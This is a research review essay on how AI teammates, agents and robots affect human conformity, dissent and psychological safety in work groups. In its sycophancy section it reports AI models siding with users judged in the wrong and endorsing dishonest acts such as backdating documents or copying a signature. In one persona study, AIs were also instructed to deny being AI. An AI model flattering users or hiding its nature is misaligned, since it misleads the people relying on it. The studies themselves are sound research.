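Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted this design to compare the influence of people with that of an AI. Their 165 participants in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. Another heard an AI's answer in a synthetic voice, and a third heard the AI's answer with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. A control group answered without hearing any other answers. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers that the first three groups heard went against what most people would choose. The AI's answers were really recordings that a member of the research team played. The first three groups answered aloud and then filled in an individual form.

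| Source of the opposing answers | Conformity index (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the form |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56.15% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, since the difference between 1.12 and 1.23 could easily be due to chance. But people facing the actors often said one thing and wrote another, while people facing the AI almost never did. One participant who had heard only the AI's answers, without reasons, asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

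The paper's account of how it built the conformity index is hard to follow, so the gap between spoken and written answers is the more useful result. Even that result isn't entirely fair, because it compares one AI with six people, and Asch's results suggest that one person would also have created little pressure. The fear of judgement appears mainly in the interviews. On questionnaires, participants facing the actors reported no more negative emotion or mental effort than those facing the AI.

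People may find it uncomfortable to contradict an AI even when they are alone. *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, by Liel and Zalmanson, reports three studies with 1,085 workers, who were given clearly wrong AI recommendations on simple, objective tasks. The workers followed these recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. Venerina and colleagues cite later work by Liel and Zalmanson in which discomfort at disagreeing with the AI explained part of the conformity. Some people who follow an AI while alone may therefore be avoiding that discomfort, and not simply trusting its answer.

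Venerina and colleagues did not test the usual situation at work, where an AI gives an answer while coworkers are listening. An employee may then worry less about the AI's answer than about whether the coworkers agree with it.

### When the AI appears to have company

Some workplaces now use several AI agents at once, which can make a person feel outnumbered before any colleague has spoken. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people in the UK and US discussed questions in a group chat with three AI agents and repeatedly rated their opinion and confidence. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, only one agent disagreed. For the rest, one disagreed at first and the other two later agreed with it.

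On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three AI agents opposed them from the start. Their opinions shifted by about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more than those of people whose agents changed position gradually. They also quickly became more confident as their opinions changed. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

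Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted or repetitive, suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a fuller paper on the experiment, distinguishes compliance, or going along with others, from conversion, a real change of belief. But no colleague was present, so participants had little reason to hide what they thought.

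In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted things such as a stranger's income with advice from one, three or five AIs. They relied on the AIs too much when the AIs largely agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Predictions were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further improvement.

Each AI in that experiment was right 70% of the time. If three such advisers made their mistakes independently, all three would be right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and all wrong in 2.7% (0.3³), so their unanimous answer would be right 93% of the time (34.3/37). Three copies of a single adviser would always agree but would still be right only 70% of the time. AI agents in a workplace may run on the same underlying model, so their agreement can be much weaker evidence than it looks, and an employee who objects to three of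 them may be disagreeing with only one opinion.

Colleagues can also start to repeat what the AI says, so that it is no longer the only one saying it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents into groups that had to develop a common way of describing an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, members wrote a description, then saw a randomly assigned partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but began to accept it as it came closer to what the rest of the group was using.

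When AI agents made up a third of the members, they contributed 60.7% of the words in the final descriptions. Agreement was also 23.1% weaker than in all-human groups, so having more AI members did not simply make everyone conform. Shapes have no correct description, and nobody loses anything by giving up "rabbit" for "triangle". Still, the pattern suggests that people who would resist an AI's view can later accept it because their colleagues seem to have accepted it.

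### A chatbot on the selection committee

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of an AI member in face-to-face teams. In it, 215 students in Germany, split into 81 teams, had to choose a pilot for an airline. The task was a "hidden profile", a puzzle in which the best choice becomes clear only when members combine facts they hold separately.

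The four candidates had ten attributes each. The best, Gamma, had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the 16 facts that every member received included all the good points of the weaker candidates and all the bad points of Gamma. The other 24 facts, which favoured Gamma, were spread among the members. Members memorised their facts, privately named a favourite and then had up to 30 minutes to discuss the decision. Every member earned a bonus if the team chose Gamma.

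Some teams had no AI. The others could consult Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, on a laptop that everyone could see. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team but didn't say how much information it had. In one version, Alex had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In the other, Alex took the place of a third team member, had only that member's facts and recommended one of the weaker candidates.

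| | No AI | Alex with all the facts | Alex with some of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| People in each team | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Unshared facts that people mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed Alex's advice | – | 79% | 41% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

(The figures for facts mentioned and advice followed come from the 70 teams with usable video.)

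Alex greatly improved decisions when it had all the facts, and more information came out in both versions with AI. This does not show that Alex made people more willing to share what they knew. Discussion increased after teams consulted Alex, and when it had every fact, members could mention a colleague's fact by reading it from the screen. The fact is equally useful to the team either way, but a concern that someone has kept to themselves will not appear on the screen.

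Teams whose chatbot, Alex, had only some of the facts questioned its answers more often than the other AI teams did, trusted it less (3.21 against 3.47 on a five-point scale) and rejected its advice more often than not. Contradicting the chatbot doesn't seem to have been very hard, but it didn't help much, because these teams mostly fell back on what their members had preferred before the discussion. Zercher and colleagues suggest that people distrusted facts that only Alex had because nobody else on the team could confirm them.

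Only eight of the 28 teams in this version chose Gamma, and each of the eight had at least one member who preferred Gamma before the discussion. Without an AI, the same was true of six of the seven successful teams. When Alex had all the facts, a team's success no longer depended on whether a member had started with the right answer, so a fully informed AI can make up for a missing dissenter. A team whose AI has only some of the facts still depends on somebody who already holds a different view and sticks to it.

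The experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when an AI's answer comes first, because everyone had privately chosen a candidate before the discussion and teams decided for themselves when to consult Alex. The members were students with no boss in the room, and the teams with the partly informed Alex had two people instead of three. The researchers did not measure whether anyone kept a disagreement with Alex to themselves. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, so a team today might find a wrong recommendation harder to fault.

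An AI can help such a group without recommending anything. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which an AI that hadn't been given the correct answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute and sometimes argued the other side. Groups agreed on the correct candidate 56.5% of the time with this help and 32.6% without it. When the AI wrote to the whole group, members also shared more information about the correct candidate. The two experiments differ too much to compare their percentages directly, but people have less to contradict when an AI asks what they know than when it starts by giving an answer.

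### An AI has no face to lose

There is a good argument that an AI should be easier to contradict than a person. Someone who points out a flaw in a colleague's forecast risks embarrassing the colleague and may suffer for it when they next work together. An AI has no office reputation or feelings about the forecast that anyone needs to protect. People often assume that anyone who helped create something will take criticism of it personally, but this concern doesn't apply to an AI's output unless a colleague regards it as their own work.

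Research on robots partly supports this argument. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one version of Asch's experiment in which people did not significantly conform to robots, and another in which they did. Tsuchiya and Baba review such work and conclude that people generally feel less social pressure from machines than from humans, although a more human-like appearance or manner can increase it. In their own experiment, presenting the AI advisers as human-like did not increase the pressure on average.

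A small workshop study from Japan gives a more direct account of people criticising an AI together. Otsuka and Murai (2025), in *Reconfiguring Collaboration*, observed two groups using Mizmi, a tool they had built for sorting notes into themes. Mizmi is based on a method called KJ-Ho, in which people normally write ideas on cards, group related cards and summarise each group in a statement. Mizmi uses language models to propose the groups and statements, which people then check and edit. One group spent an hour and a half on survey answers from an earlier workshop. The other spent 11 hours planning a real project.

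Participants found Mizmi's output "a bit off", and some liked this. One explained that the AI's text wasn't exactly what anyone had written, so nobody felt that it had to be right, and there was little conflict. People could therefore criticize the text without criticizing a colleague. A participant also said everyone could easily say what they really thought. Otsuka and Murai interpret this as psychological safety, and describe the group as inspecting the AI's work side by side, when they might otherwise have negotiated with one another.

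The AI may have been easy to criticise as much because of its wording as because it has no feelings. The researchers had instructed it to use phrases such as "seems to suggest", look for surprising facts and avoid firm conclusions. A slightly odd, tentative suggestion is easier for people to correct than a confident forecast with three decimal places.

The study is also very small. Apart from the interviewers, it had five participants, all men in their thirties or forties and most of them experienced facilitators. It didn't compare them with groups working without the AI or count objections, and its evidence on safety comes from interviews, one of them a month after the session. Having an AI to criticise doesn't seem to have removed the influence of the other people. One participant in the longer session admitted he didn't know whether "the atmosphere" in the room had prompted some of his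 remarks, and he wanted to look at the conclusions again alone or with his family.

### A forecast the manager has already praised

No participant in these experiments had to contradict an AI whose answer their own manager had just praised. The manager's praise might matter more than the AI itself when people decide whether to disagree.

An AI forecasts that a company will sell 1,100 machines next spring by adding 10% to last spring's sales of 1,000. A junior analyst remembers that 150 of last spring's machines went to a customer that has since closed. Without that order, the same growth rate gives 935 machines. The analyst is only about 70% sure that the forecast is too high, because the sales team may have found a replacement customer.

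Suppose that staying quiet is worth nothing to the analyst. Speaking up brings a gain, G, if the analyst turns out to be right and a loss, L, if not. If p is the analyst's estimate of the chance of being right, speaking up is worthwhile when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

The values below are invented, but they follow the concerns that people commonly give for staying silent.

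| What the analyst would be contradicting | G | L | How sure the analyst must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's forecast, before anyone has commented | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| A colleague's own forecast | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| The AI's forecast, after the manager has praised it to the team | 1 | 6 | 86% |
| The same praised forecast, but in private with the manager | 3 | 2 | 40% |

At 70%, the analyst would speak up in every case except the meeting where the manager has praised the forecast. The AI's forecast is otherwise easier to challenge than a colleague's because no person made it, which fits the argument about face. The manager's praise reverses this, even though the AI, the mistake and the analyst's evidence are the same. The analyst gains less from being right, because the correction embarrasses the manager in public. A wrong challenge also does the analyst more harm, because it contradicts the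 boss as well as the AI, and people can judge someone harshly for overriding an AI and getting it wrong.

Other endorsements would fall in between. If a colleague spent the morning refining the prompt and proudly presents the forecast, criticising it may feel much like criticising that colleague's own work. If the manager chose the AI system but has not seen this forecast, the analyst is freer to criticise it, though perhaps less so than if the company had switched to the system over the manager's objections.

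Praise can also weaken the analyst's belief that anything is wrong. The manager has more experience and might know about a new customer. If the analyst's confidence falls from 70% to 35%, even a private conversation no longer seems worthwhile. The analyst who expected the boss to side with the AI now doubts their own competence, and in either case doesn't mention the closed customer. If the manager had asked everyone for an estimate before opening the AI's forecast, the analyst could have said 935 without contradicting anybody.

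## Supportive, critical and flattering AI teammates

Suppose the analyst who remembers the closed customer posts the lower forecast of 935 machines in the team's chat. An AI teammate might reply "Good catch, what do the others think?" or "Really? Not convinced." Either reply shows everyone in the chat what happens to a person who raises a doubt, though it adds little information about the customer. Developers can give an AI a persona, meaning a consistent manner such as supportive or contrarian, so an organisation can partly choose which kind of reply its staff see.

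### Ten minutes with Kevin, Stuart and Bob

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested two AI personas on 905 people recruited online. Each person joined a three-member text chat under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Some groups were all human, and others had one or two AI members. The researchers did not tell participants that a teammate might be an AI, and they instructed the AIs to deny being one if asked.

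Each group worked on one of three tasks. Some ranked 12 items from a plane wreck by how useful they would be for surviving in deep snow, a puzzle with a standard expert answer. Some decided whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger or ten pedestrians, or choose at random. The rest made up the plot of a film about an artificial general intelligence. Participants did the task alone, discussed it for ten minutes and then did it alone again.

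An AI member checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting each time, or roughly 12 messages per discussion. The supportive persona praised ideas, thanked people, asked for their opinions and disagreed gently. The contrarian persona had instructions to challenge or dismiss suggestions, to "be blunt, abrupt, mildly dismissive" and occasionally to sound annoyed or indifferent. Yan and colleagues describe both personas as constructive, but the contrarian one was rude as well as critical, so the experiment can't separate the effects of disagreement and rudeness.

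Participants could hardly tell AI teammates from human ones. They labelled an AI teammate as an AI 30.8% of the time, but they labelled human teammates as AIs almost as often (27.6%). They mistook the AI for a person 52.4% of the time and were unsure in the remaining cases.

### What the personas changed

After the discussion, participants filled in Edmondson's seven-item questionnaire on psychological safety, which includes statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Two raters who didn't know which groups contained AIs scored the quality of each discussion.

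One contrarian AI among two people lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups (95% interval 0.33 to 1.01). Two contrarian AIs with one person lowered it by 0.88. One supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 but did not reliably change safety. These headline figures apply only to the film task, which the statistical model used as its reference point. Subtracting the averages of the all-human groups gives the effects for all three tasks, again in standard deviations:

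| | Film plot | Survival ranking | Car dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, one contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| Safety, two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | −0.60 | −0.58 |
| Safety, one supportive AI | +0.15 | 0.00 | +0.35 |
| Discussion quality, one contrarian AI | −0.86 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Discussion quality, one supportive AI | +0.59 | +0.73 | +0.66 |

A single contrarian AI made almost no difference to safety in the car dilemma, and it clearly damaged the discussion only in the film task. Perhaps people mind more when someone dismisses a story they have just invented than when someone disputes the usefulness of a compass. The variation between tasks could also be chance, since none of it remained significant after Yan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Either way, the experiment is weaker evidence for a general effect of one contrarian AI than it appears from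 the headline figures. A supportive AI improved discussion much more evenly across tasks.

The drop in safety also started from a high level. In the film task, the median total safety score was 35 out of 49 in groups with one contrarian AI and about 40 in groups with supportive AIs. These totals equal average answers of 5.0 and 5.7 on a seven-point scale, so most people in groups with the contrarian AI still described their team as fairly safe.

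The discussion quality scores need more caution. Because the raters didn't know which members were AIs, they scored everybody's messages together. Under their guidelines, a group got the lowest mark for engagement when members ignored or dismissed ideas, and the highest mark for progress when it reached a well-reasoned consensus. A dozen dismissive messages from an AI would therefore lower a group's score, and a dozen encouraging ones would raise it, even if the two people in the group talked exactly as they would have otherwise.

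After the survival discussion, people who had worked with one contrarian AI improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people from all-human groups. Being challenged may have made them think again, but there is little evidence that the disagreement itself helped, because the difference between one contrarian and one supportive AI was not significant after correction. People from all five kinds of group with an AI improved more on average than those from all-human groups, by 0.39 to 0.85 standard deviations, although only two of these differences remained significant after correction. One of the two was for groups with two supportive AIs. The survival exercise is a classic with a published solution, so the AIs may simply have known good answers.

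Yan and colleagues also looked for the features of the contrarian AI's language that made people feel less safe. They counted nine types of wording, such as positive emotion, politeness and conflict, and found that together these explained little of the drop in how safe people felt. They suggest that timing or turn-taking may be responsible, but both personas followed the same timing rules. A more likely reason is that counting words misses a lot of rudeness. For example, "whatever" is not a hostile word in itself, but it is discouraging as a reply to somebody's idea.

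### A second paper, probably on the same people

*Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) reports very similar results for 224 people in 97 groups who worked on the film plot. Of these groups, 30 were all human, 33 had one supportive AI and 34 had one contrarian AI. Psychological safety was lower in the contrarian groups than in the all-human groups by about 15% of the scale's range. At that difference, a random person from an all-human group would report feeling safer than a random person from a contrarian group about 70% of the time. People in contrarian groups were also less satisfied with the teamwork. The supportive AI did not raise safety, and neither persona changed the creativity of people's own plots afterwards.

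The two samples probably overlap, so this may not be a true replication. The papers share several authors, the task, the timing rules for the AIs and a pilot test with identical results. Both have exactly 90 people in all-human groups on the film task. Jin and colleagues report that participants detected 31.6% of contrarian and 25.5% of supportive AIs, while the statistical model in the larger paper implies 31.4% and 25.4%. However, Jin and colleagues describe all their participants as university students, while Yan and colleagues list only 61 students among 905 people. Neither paper settles whether the samples overlap, so it is safest to treat them as two analyses of one experiment. This means that nobody has yet independently confirmed the drop in safety.

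### Feeling less safe and objecting less

The companion paper is still useful because it looks at what members wrote as well as how they felt. Coders labelled each of 2,879 messages by its main purpose, such as offering an idea, agreeing or challenging. The chance that a challenge came straight after an idea was 26 percentage points higher in contrarian groups than in supportive ones. In 38% of contrarian groups, the discussion moved at some point from an idea to a challenge and then to a message that combined several ideas, compared with 13% of all-human groups and 12% of supportive groups.

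The groups that felt least safe had the most objections in their chats, but we can't tell whether the people in them spoke up more or less. The analysis combines messages from people and AIs, and the AIs made most of the challenges. When Jin and colleagues sorted members by their style of discussion, all seven "hard challengers" were AIs. People made up 42 of the 51 "constructive challengers", who mixed objections with agreement. To measure how much people spoke up, one would have to compare the number of challenges they made in each kind of group.

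Even that number would not show what they kept to themselves. Suppose two people in an all-human group raise four objections and withhold none. With a contrarian AI in the group, they might raise six because it gives them more to argue with, but also withhold two ideas after seeing how it treated the last one. Voice and silence would both have risen. This is a realistic possibility because Sherf and colleagues found that psychological safety is much more closely linked to silence than to voice. The questionnaire scores might reflect the discomfort that led people to withhold those two ideas, but they could equally reflect annoyance with one curt stranger.

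The opposite worry with the supportive AI is that its constant praise might discourage people from criticising weak ideas. The chats offer some evidence of this, as agreement followed agreement more often in supportive groups than in contrarian ones. But supportive groups were about as likely as all-human groups to challenge an idea and then build on it, so the AI's friendliness does not seem to have stopped people from offering their usual criticism.

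### When people know that it is an AI

The persona experiment didn't tell participants that the assistant was an AI, so it can't show how a disclosed assistant would affect psychological safety. Companies that add an assistant to a team chat normally disclose what it is. About half the time, participants thought the dismissive remarks came from another person, and people have good reason to expect a rude colleague to be rude again the next time they make a mistake.

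People might shrug off the same remarks if they knew an AI had written them. In the conformity experiment by Venerina and colleagues, participants often hid their real opinion from a group of people but hardly ever from an AI. Teammates might even come to treat a contrarian as a joke if they knew it was an AI. But the effect may be stronger at work, because an employee can't leave after ten minutes, may suspect that managers read the chat, and may take a harsh AI as a sign of how the company wants people to treat one another.

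Yan and colleagues argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because they still found an effect of the personas after controlling for each participant's ability to tell AIs from people. However, participants' guesses were barely better than chance, and someone who correctly guesses that Stuart is an AI is in a different position from an employee who has been told. The check is also hard to rely on because parts of the paper's appendix describe the detection score as a measure of depression. The researchers leave experiments with disclosed AIs to future work.

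The contrarian persona was also an extreme case. Few companies would buy an assistant that answers "idc" ("I don't care"). A critical assistant at work would more likely ask whether the forecast includes the closed customer. The experiment had no persona that disagreed this civilly.

### A female voice in a mostly male team

An AI's apparent gender may also affect who joins in. In *The Sound of Support*, Hwang and Won (2024) put people into teams where men or women were outnumbered and added an agent with a male or female voice. Outnumbered participants talked more when the agent's voice matched their gender. With a matching voice, the women also contributed more ideas, but the men concentrated less on the task.

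This study recorded how much people took part, which is closer to speaking up than a safety questionnaire. Unlike systems that present a minority's case to the group, the agent did not have to argue on the women's behalf. But a researcher controlled it behind the scenes, so the study shows how people responded to a voice but not what an AI system can do by itself. Contributing more ideas is also easier than telling the majority that its plan is wrong.

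### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Supportive replies become a bigger problem when someone asks an AI whether they have done anything wrong. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster did behave badly. The 11 AI models they tested sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

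The models also endorsed many harmful or dishonest actions, including some at work. One user was thinking of claiming to have sent documents earlier than they had, and another of copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Among replies that clearly took a position on statements like these, 47% endorsed the action. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Newer models may behave differently.

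Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect readers. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, such as one over household duties, in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

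Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three ratings into one score for willingness to repair the conflict. The table compares participants the AI had backed with those it had faulted.

| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
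|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The effects were smallest in the most realistic of the three situations, where people discussed their own conflicts. Flattery there lowered willingness to repair by about half a point, or 10%. People know more about their own conflicts than about a paragraph they have just read, and they have usually partly made up their minds.

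There was no comparison group with a neutral AI or no AI, so the differences could arise because flattery made people less willing to apologise, because criticism made them more willing, or both. In the third experiment, the researchers also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

Unlike the persona experiment, the first experiment varied tone separately from content. Some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine, and each kind either backed or faulted the user. Whether a reply endorsed users' behaviour affected how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the conflict, but its tone made no significant difference to either.

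Labelling the reply as coming from an AI or from a person made no significant difference either, which gives reason to doubt that people discount output they know comes from an AI. This doesn't fill the gap left by Yan and colleagues, though, because being persuaded by a private reply is different from feeling safe in a group. Participants who thought their adviser was more objective were influenced more strongly, and many described the flattering AI as fair or unbiased.

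Participants in the live chat rated the flattering AI's replies about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. An organisation that chooses an assistant based on staff preference could easily end up with the one least likely to tell staff when they have made a mistake.

### From a quarrel to a mistake at work

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts and measured intentions, so their results bear only indirectly on error reporting. But apologising and reporting one's own mistake both require a person to accept some responsibility and tell somebody who may be displeased.

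Suppose a payroll clerk misreads a confusing form and enters the wrong rate, but corrects it an hour later, before anyone has been paid. The clerk asks an AI assistant whether to mention this near miss to the manager. The assistant replies that catching the error shows how careful the clerk is and that there's no need to bother anyone. The clerk tells nobody, and the next person to use the form makes the same mistake.

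It would be harder for an AI to reassure the clerk that the rate had been correct than to reassure someone that they were right in a quarrel, because a rate is less open to interpretation. Flattery at work is therefore more likely to affect whether people think an error was their fault or matters enough to report. The clerk is silent about a known mistake, but a colleague whom an AI has persuaded that a risky shortcut was good practice no longer sees a mistake to report.

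The exploratory part of the study suggests one way this could happen. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. In the payroll case, the people left out would be the colleagues who use the form next and the employees who might be underpaid.

The effect at work could be smaller than in the experiments, because many organisations make some reports compulsory, which leaves less room for an assistant's opinion to matter. It could also be larger, because employees have more to lose from admitting a mistake than most people have from apologising to a friend. The loan officers in Chan's experiment avoided explanations more when their pay depended on the outcome, and a worried employee could similarly use an assistant's reassurance as a respectable reason to keep quiet.

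There is also a case for reassurance, because people hide mistakes partly out of shame, and a kind reply might give a frightened employee the confidence to tell the manager. The experiment on tone suggests that kindness need not make people less willing to make amends, since those told they were wrong were about as willing after a warm reply as after a neutral one. An assistant could tell the clerk that the form is easy to misread and that this is why the manager should hear about it.

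## AI teammates that admit mistakes or raise concerns

Suppose the payroll clerk's assistant misreads the confusing form. It could correct the rate without comment, or post in the team's chat that it got the rate wrong and why. People tend to disclose more about themselves after someone else has. If this also happens when a machine discloses something, the assistant's admission might make it easier for the clerk to mention a similar mistake. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments with a robot, both older than current AI assistants.

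### A robot that says sorry

Sebo, Traeger and colleagues (2018), in *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability*, had teams of three people play a railway-building game with Echo, a small humanoid robot. All four players had 40 seconds to lay their own section of track on a tablet, and the team lost the round if any section failed. Each player could see the team's result and their own, but not the other players' results, so people could keep quiet about having caused a loss. The researchers rigged the game to withhold pieces sometimes, and every player, including Echo, failed exactly twice in 30 rounds. To make failure embarrassing, they told participants that the game was made for children, who played it easily.

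Echo made a remark after every round. In 18 teams the remarks were "vulnerable", which meant admissions, self-doubt, personal stories and jokes. After losing a round for the team, Echo said, "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round", and added that robots make mistakes too. In the other 17 teams, Echo made only factual remarks. After the same failure, it said at least one of the 32 pieces was in the wrong place, but not whose it was.

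Two coders watched videos of the rounds in which somebody had failed. The table shows how often people reacted in various ways.

| Reaction to a mistake | Vulnerable robot | Neutral robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting one's own failure | 87% | 87% | 0.617 |
| Explaining one's own failure | 71% | 51% | 0.039 |
| Apologising for it | 14% | 14% | 0.657 |
| Consoling the person who failed | 20% | 13% | 0.039 |
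| Blaming the person who failed | 6% | 12% | 0.172 |
| Laughing together | 31% | 19% | 0.041 |

The odds that people explained their failure were about three times as high with the vulnerable robot, after adjusting for factors such as age and extraversion. The paper reports the same odds ratio and p-value for consoling. This is probably a copying error, since the raw percentages imply a ratio of only about 1.7.

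Admitting the failure is the closest of these reactions to error reporting, and Echo's manner made no difference to it. Nearly everyone admitted the failure anyway, so there was little room for improvement. Echo's manner did affect whether people went on to explain what had happened. Explanations are useful to a team trying to learn from a mistake, but the paper's example is "The game disabled the piece I needed!" That excuse was true in this game, but at work it can be easier to explain a mistake than to admit it if the explanation puts the blame elsewhere.

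The statistical evidence for this result is also weak. Sebo and colleagues compared 16 behaviours and found three differences, all only just significant. None would remain significant after a standard correction for 16 comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.003. Scores on Edmondson's psychological safety questionnaire were almost the same in both conditions (5.62 and 5.53 out of 7). The researchers suggest that the questionnaire suits established work teams better than groups of near-strangers.

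Echo failed only twice, so most of its 30 remarks were not about its own mistakes. The jokes may have had more effect than the apologies. The neutral robot may also have made people tense, because some participants found its running count of rounds and errors stressful or judgemental.

### More talk, but about what?

*Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020) helps with that last problem by adding a third kind of robot. In the study, 153 people in 51 groups played the same 30 rounds, each group with the vulnerable robot, the neutral one, or one that said nothing at the end of a round.

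| | Vulnerable | Neutral | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking time per person | 254 seconds | 124 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Imbalance in who talked | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Imbalance in whom people talked to | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

People in teams with the vulnerable robot talked twice as much as people in teams with the neutral or silent robot, a difference of 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations. Most of the extra talk was between the humans. The neutral robot did not reduce conversation compared with the silent one, so the vulnerable remarks seem to have increased it.

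The evidence that the vulnerable robot made conversation more equal is weaker. The first measure of imbalance compares each person's share of the group's talking with an equal third:

imbalance = 1.5 × |share − 1/3|

The score is 0 for someone who does exactly a third of the talking and 1 for someone who does all of it. A score of 0.25 means someone did either half or a sixth of the talking, and 0.14 means about 43% or 24%. Talking time was equally balanced with the vulnerable and neutral robots, and less balanced with the silent one. People also divided their remarks between their two human teammates more evenly with the vulnerable robot than with the silent one, but the difference between the vulnerable and neutral robots could be due to chance (p = 0.16). A robot that talks may therefore be enough to even out a conversation, whether or not it admits mistakes.

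People can also talk more without speaking up about problems. Traeger and colleagues sorted remarks into new comments and responses but did not count how many raised a problem or doubt, so "Alright, we need to beat the top team" counted as much as a warning would have.

The two papers may share most of their data. The first analysed 35 groups, all with a talking robot, and adding 16 groups with a silent robot would give the 51 in the second. This is only an inference from the group counts, but if it is right, the second paper is a further analysis of the first experiment, not a replication. In both papers, most participants barely knew each other, no manager was watching, and no one's job was at risk.

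### What has happened with language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the game with a language-model assistant that admits its errors. The nearest experiment found the opposite of what the robot studies would suggest. In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 50 people sort plastic pipe fittings for about 17 minutes beside a robot arm that made small talk using GPT-4o. The robot shared little about itself with half of them, while with the rest it also mentioned invented experiences and earlier conversations with other people. Participants disclosed less about themselves to the more forthcoming robot (p = 0.042). They also rated it lower as a teammate, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale once the analysis adjusted for their backgrounds.

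Some participants found it disingenuous for a machine to make personal conversation. One worried about privacy, thinking "it's just gonna share what I say to like another worker", and stopped talking to the machine. An office assistant could cause the same worry by telling a clerk who has misread a form that three colleagues made the same mistake this month. The remark would reassure the clerk about the mistake, but it would also show that the assistant repeats what people tell it.

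This was one person chatting with one machine about hobbies, so it is weak evidence about a team discussing errors. The relevance of what the machine discloses may also matter. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people disclosed more after a computer or chatbot had done so, though the benefits depended on whether the disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate. An admission about the pay form is more relevant to the clerk than a robot arm's invented past.

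Friendliness alone doesn't seem to make people talk more in text chats. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found that learners wrote a median of 10 messages in all-human groups, 12 with a supportive AI and 11 with a contrarian one, but the differences were not significant. Learners with an AI didn't share the conversation more equally either. Friendliness has also done little to make people feel safer. Yan and colleagues found no reliable gain from a supportive persona. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, safety scores were 6.06 with a robot's encouragement and 5.92 without it, a difference too small for the researchers to claim an improvement.

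Current assistants may be more influential than Echo, which was one of four players. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025) found that GPT-4 teammates often took the lead in planning and guiding a group's decisions. Sebo and colleagues cite research in which leaders who showed vulnerability made their teams feel safer. An admission from an AI that steers the discussion might therefore have more effect, though no experiment has tested this.

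The evidence is better on what happens when an AI never admits ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films. Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the last, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the rates were 35% without AI and 1% with it. Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones raised the 1% rate only to 7%.

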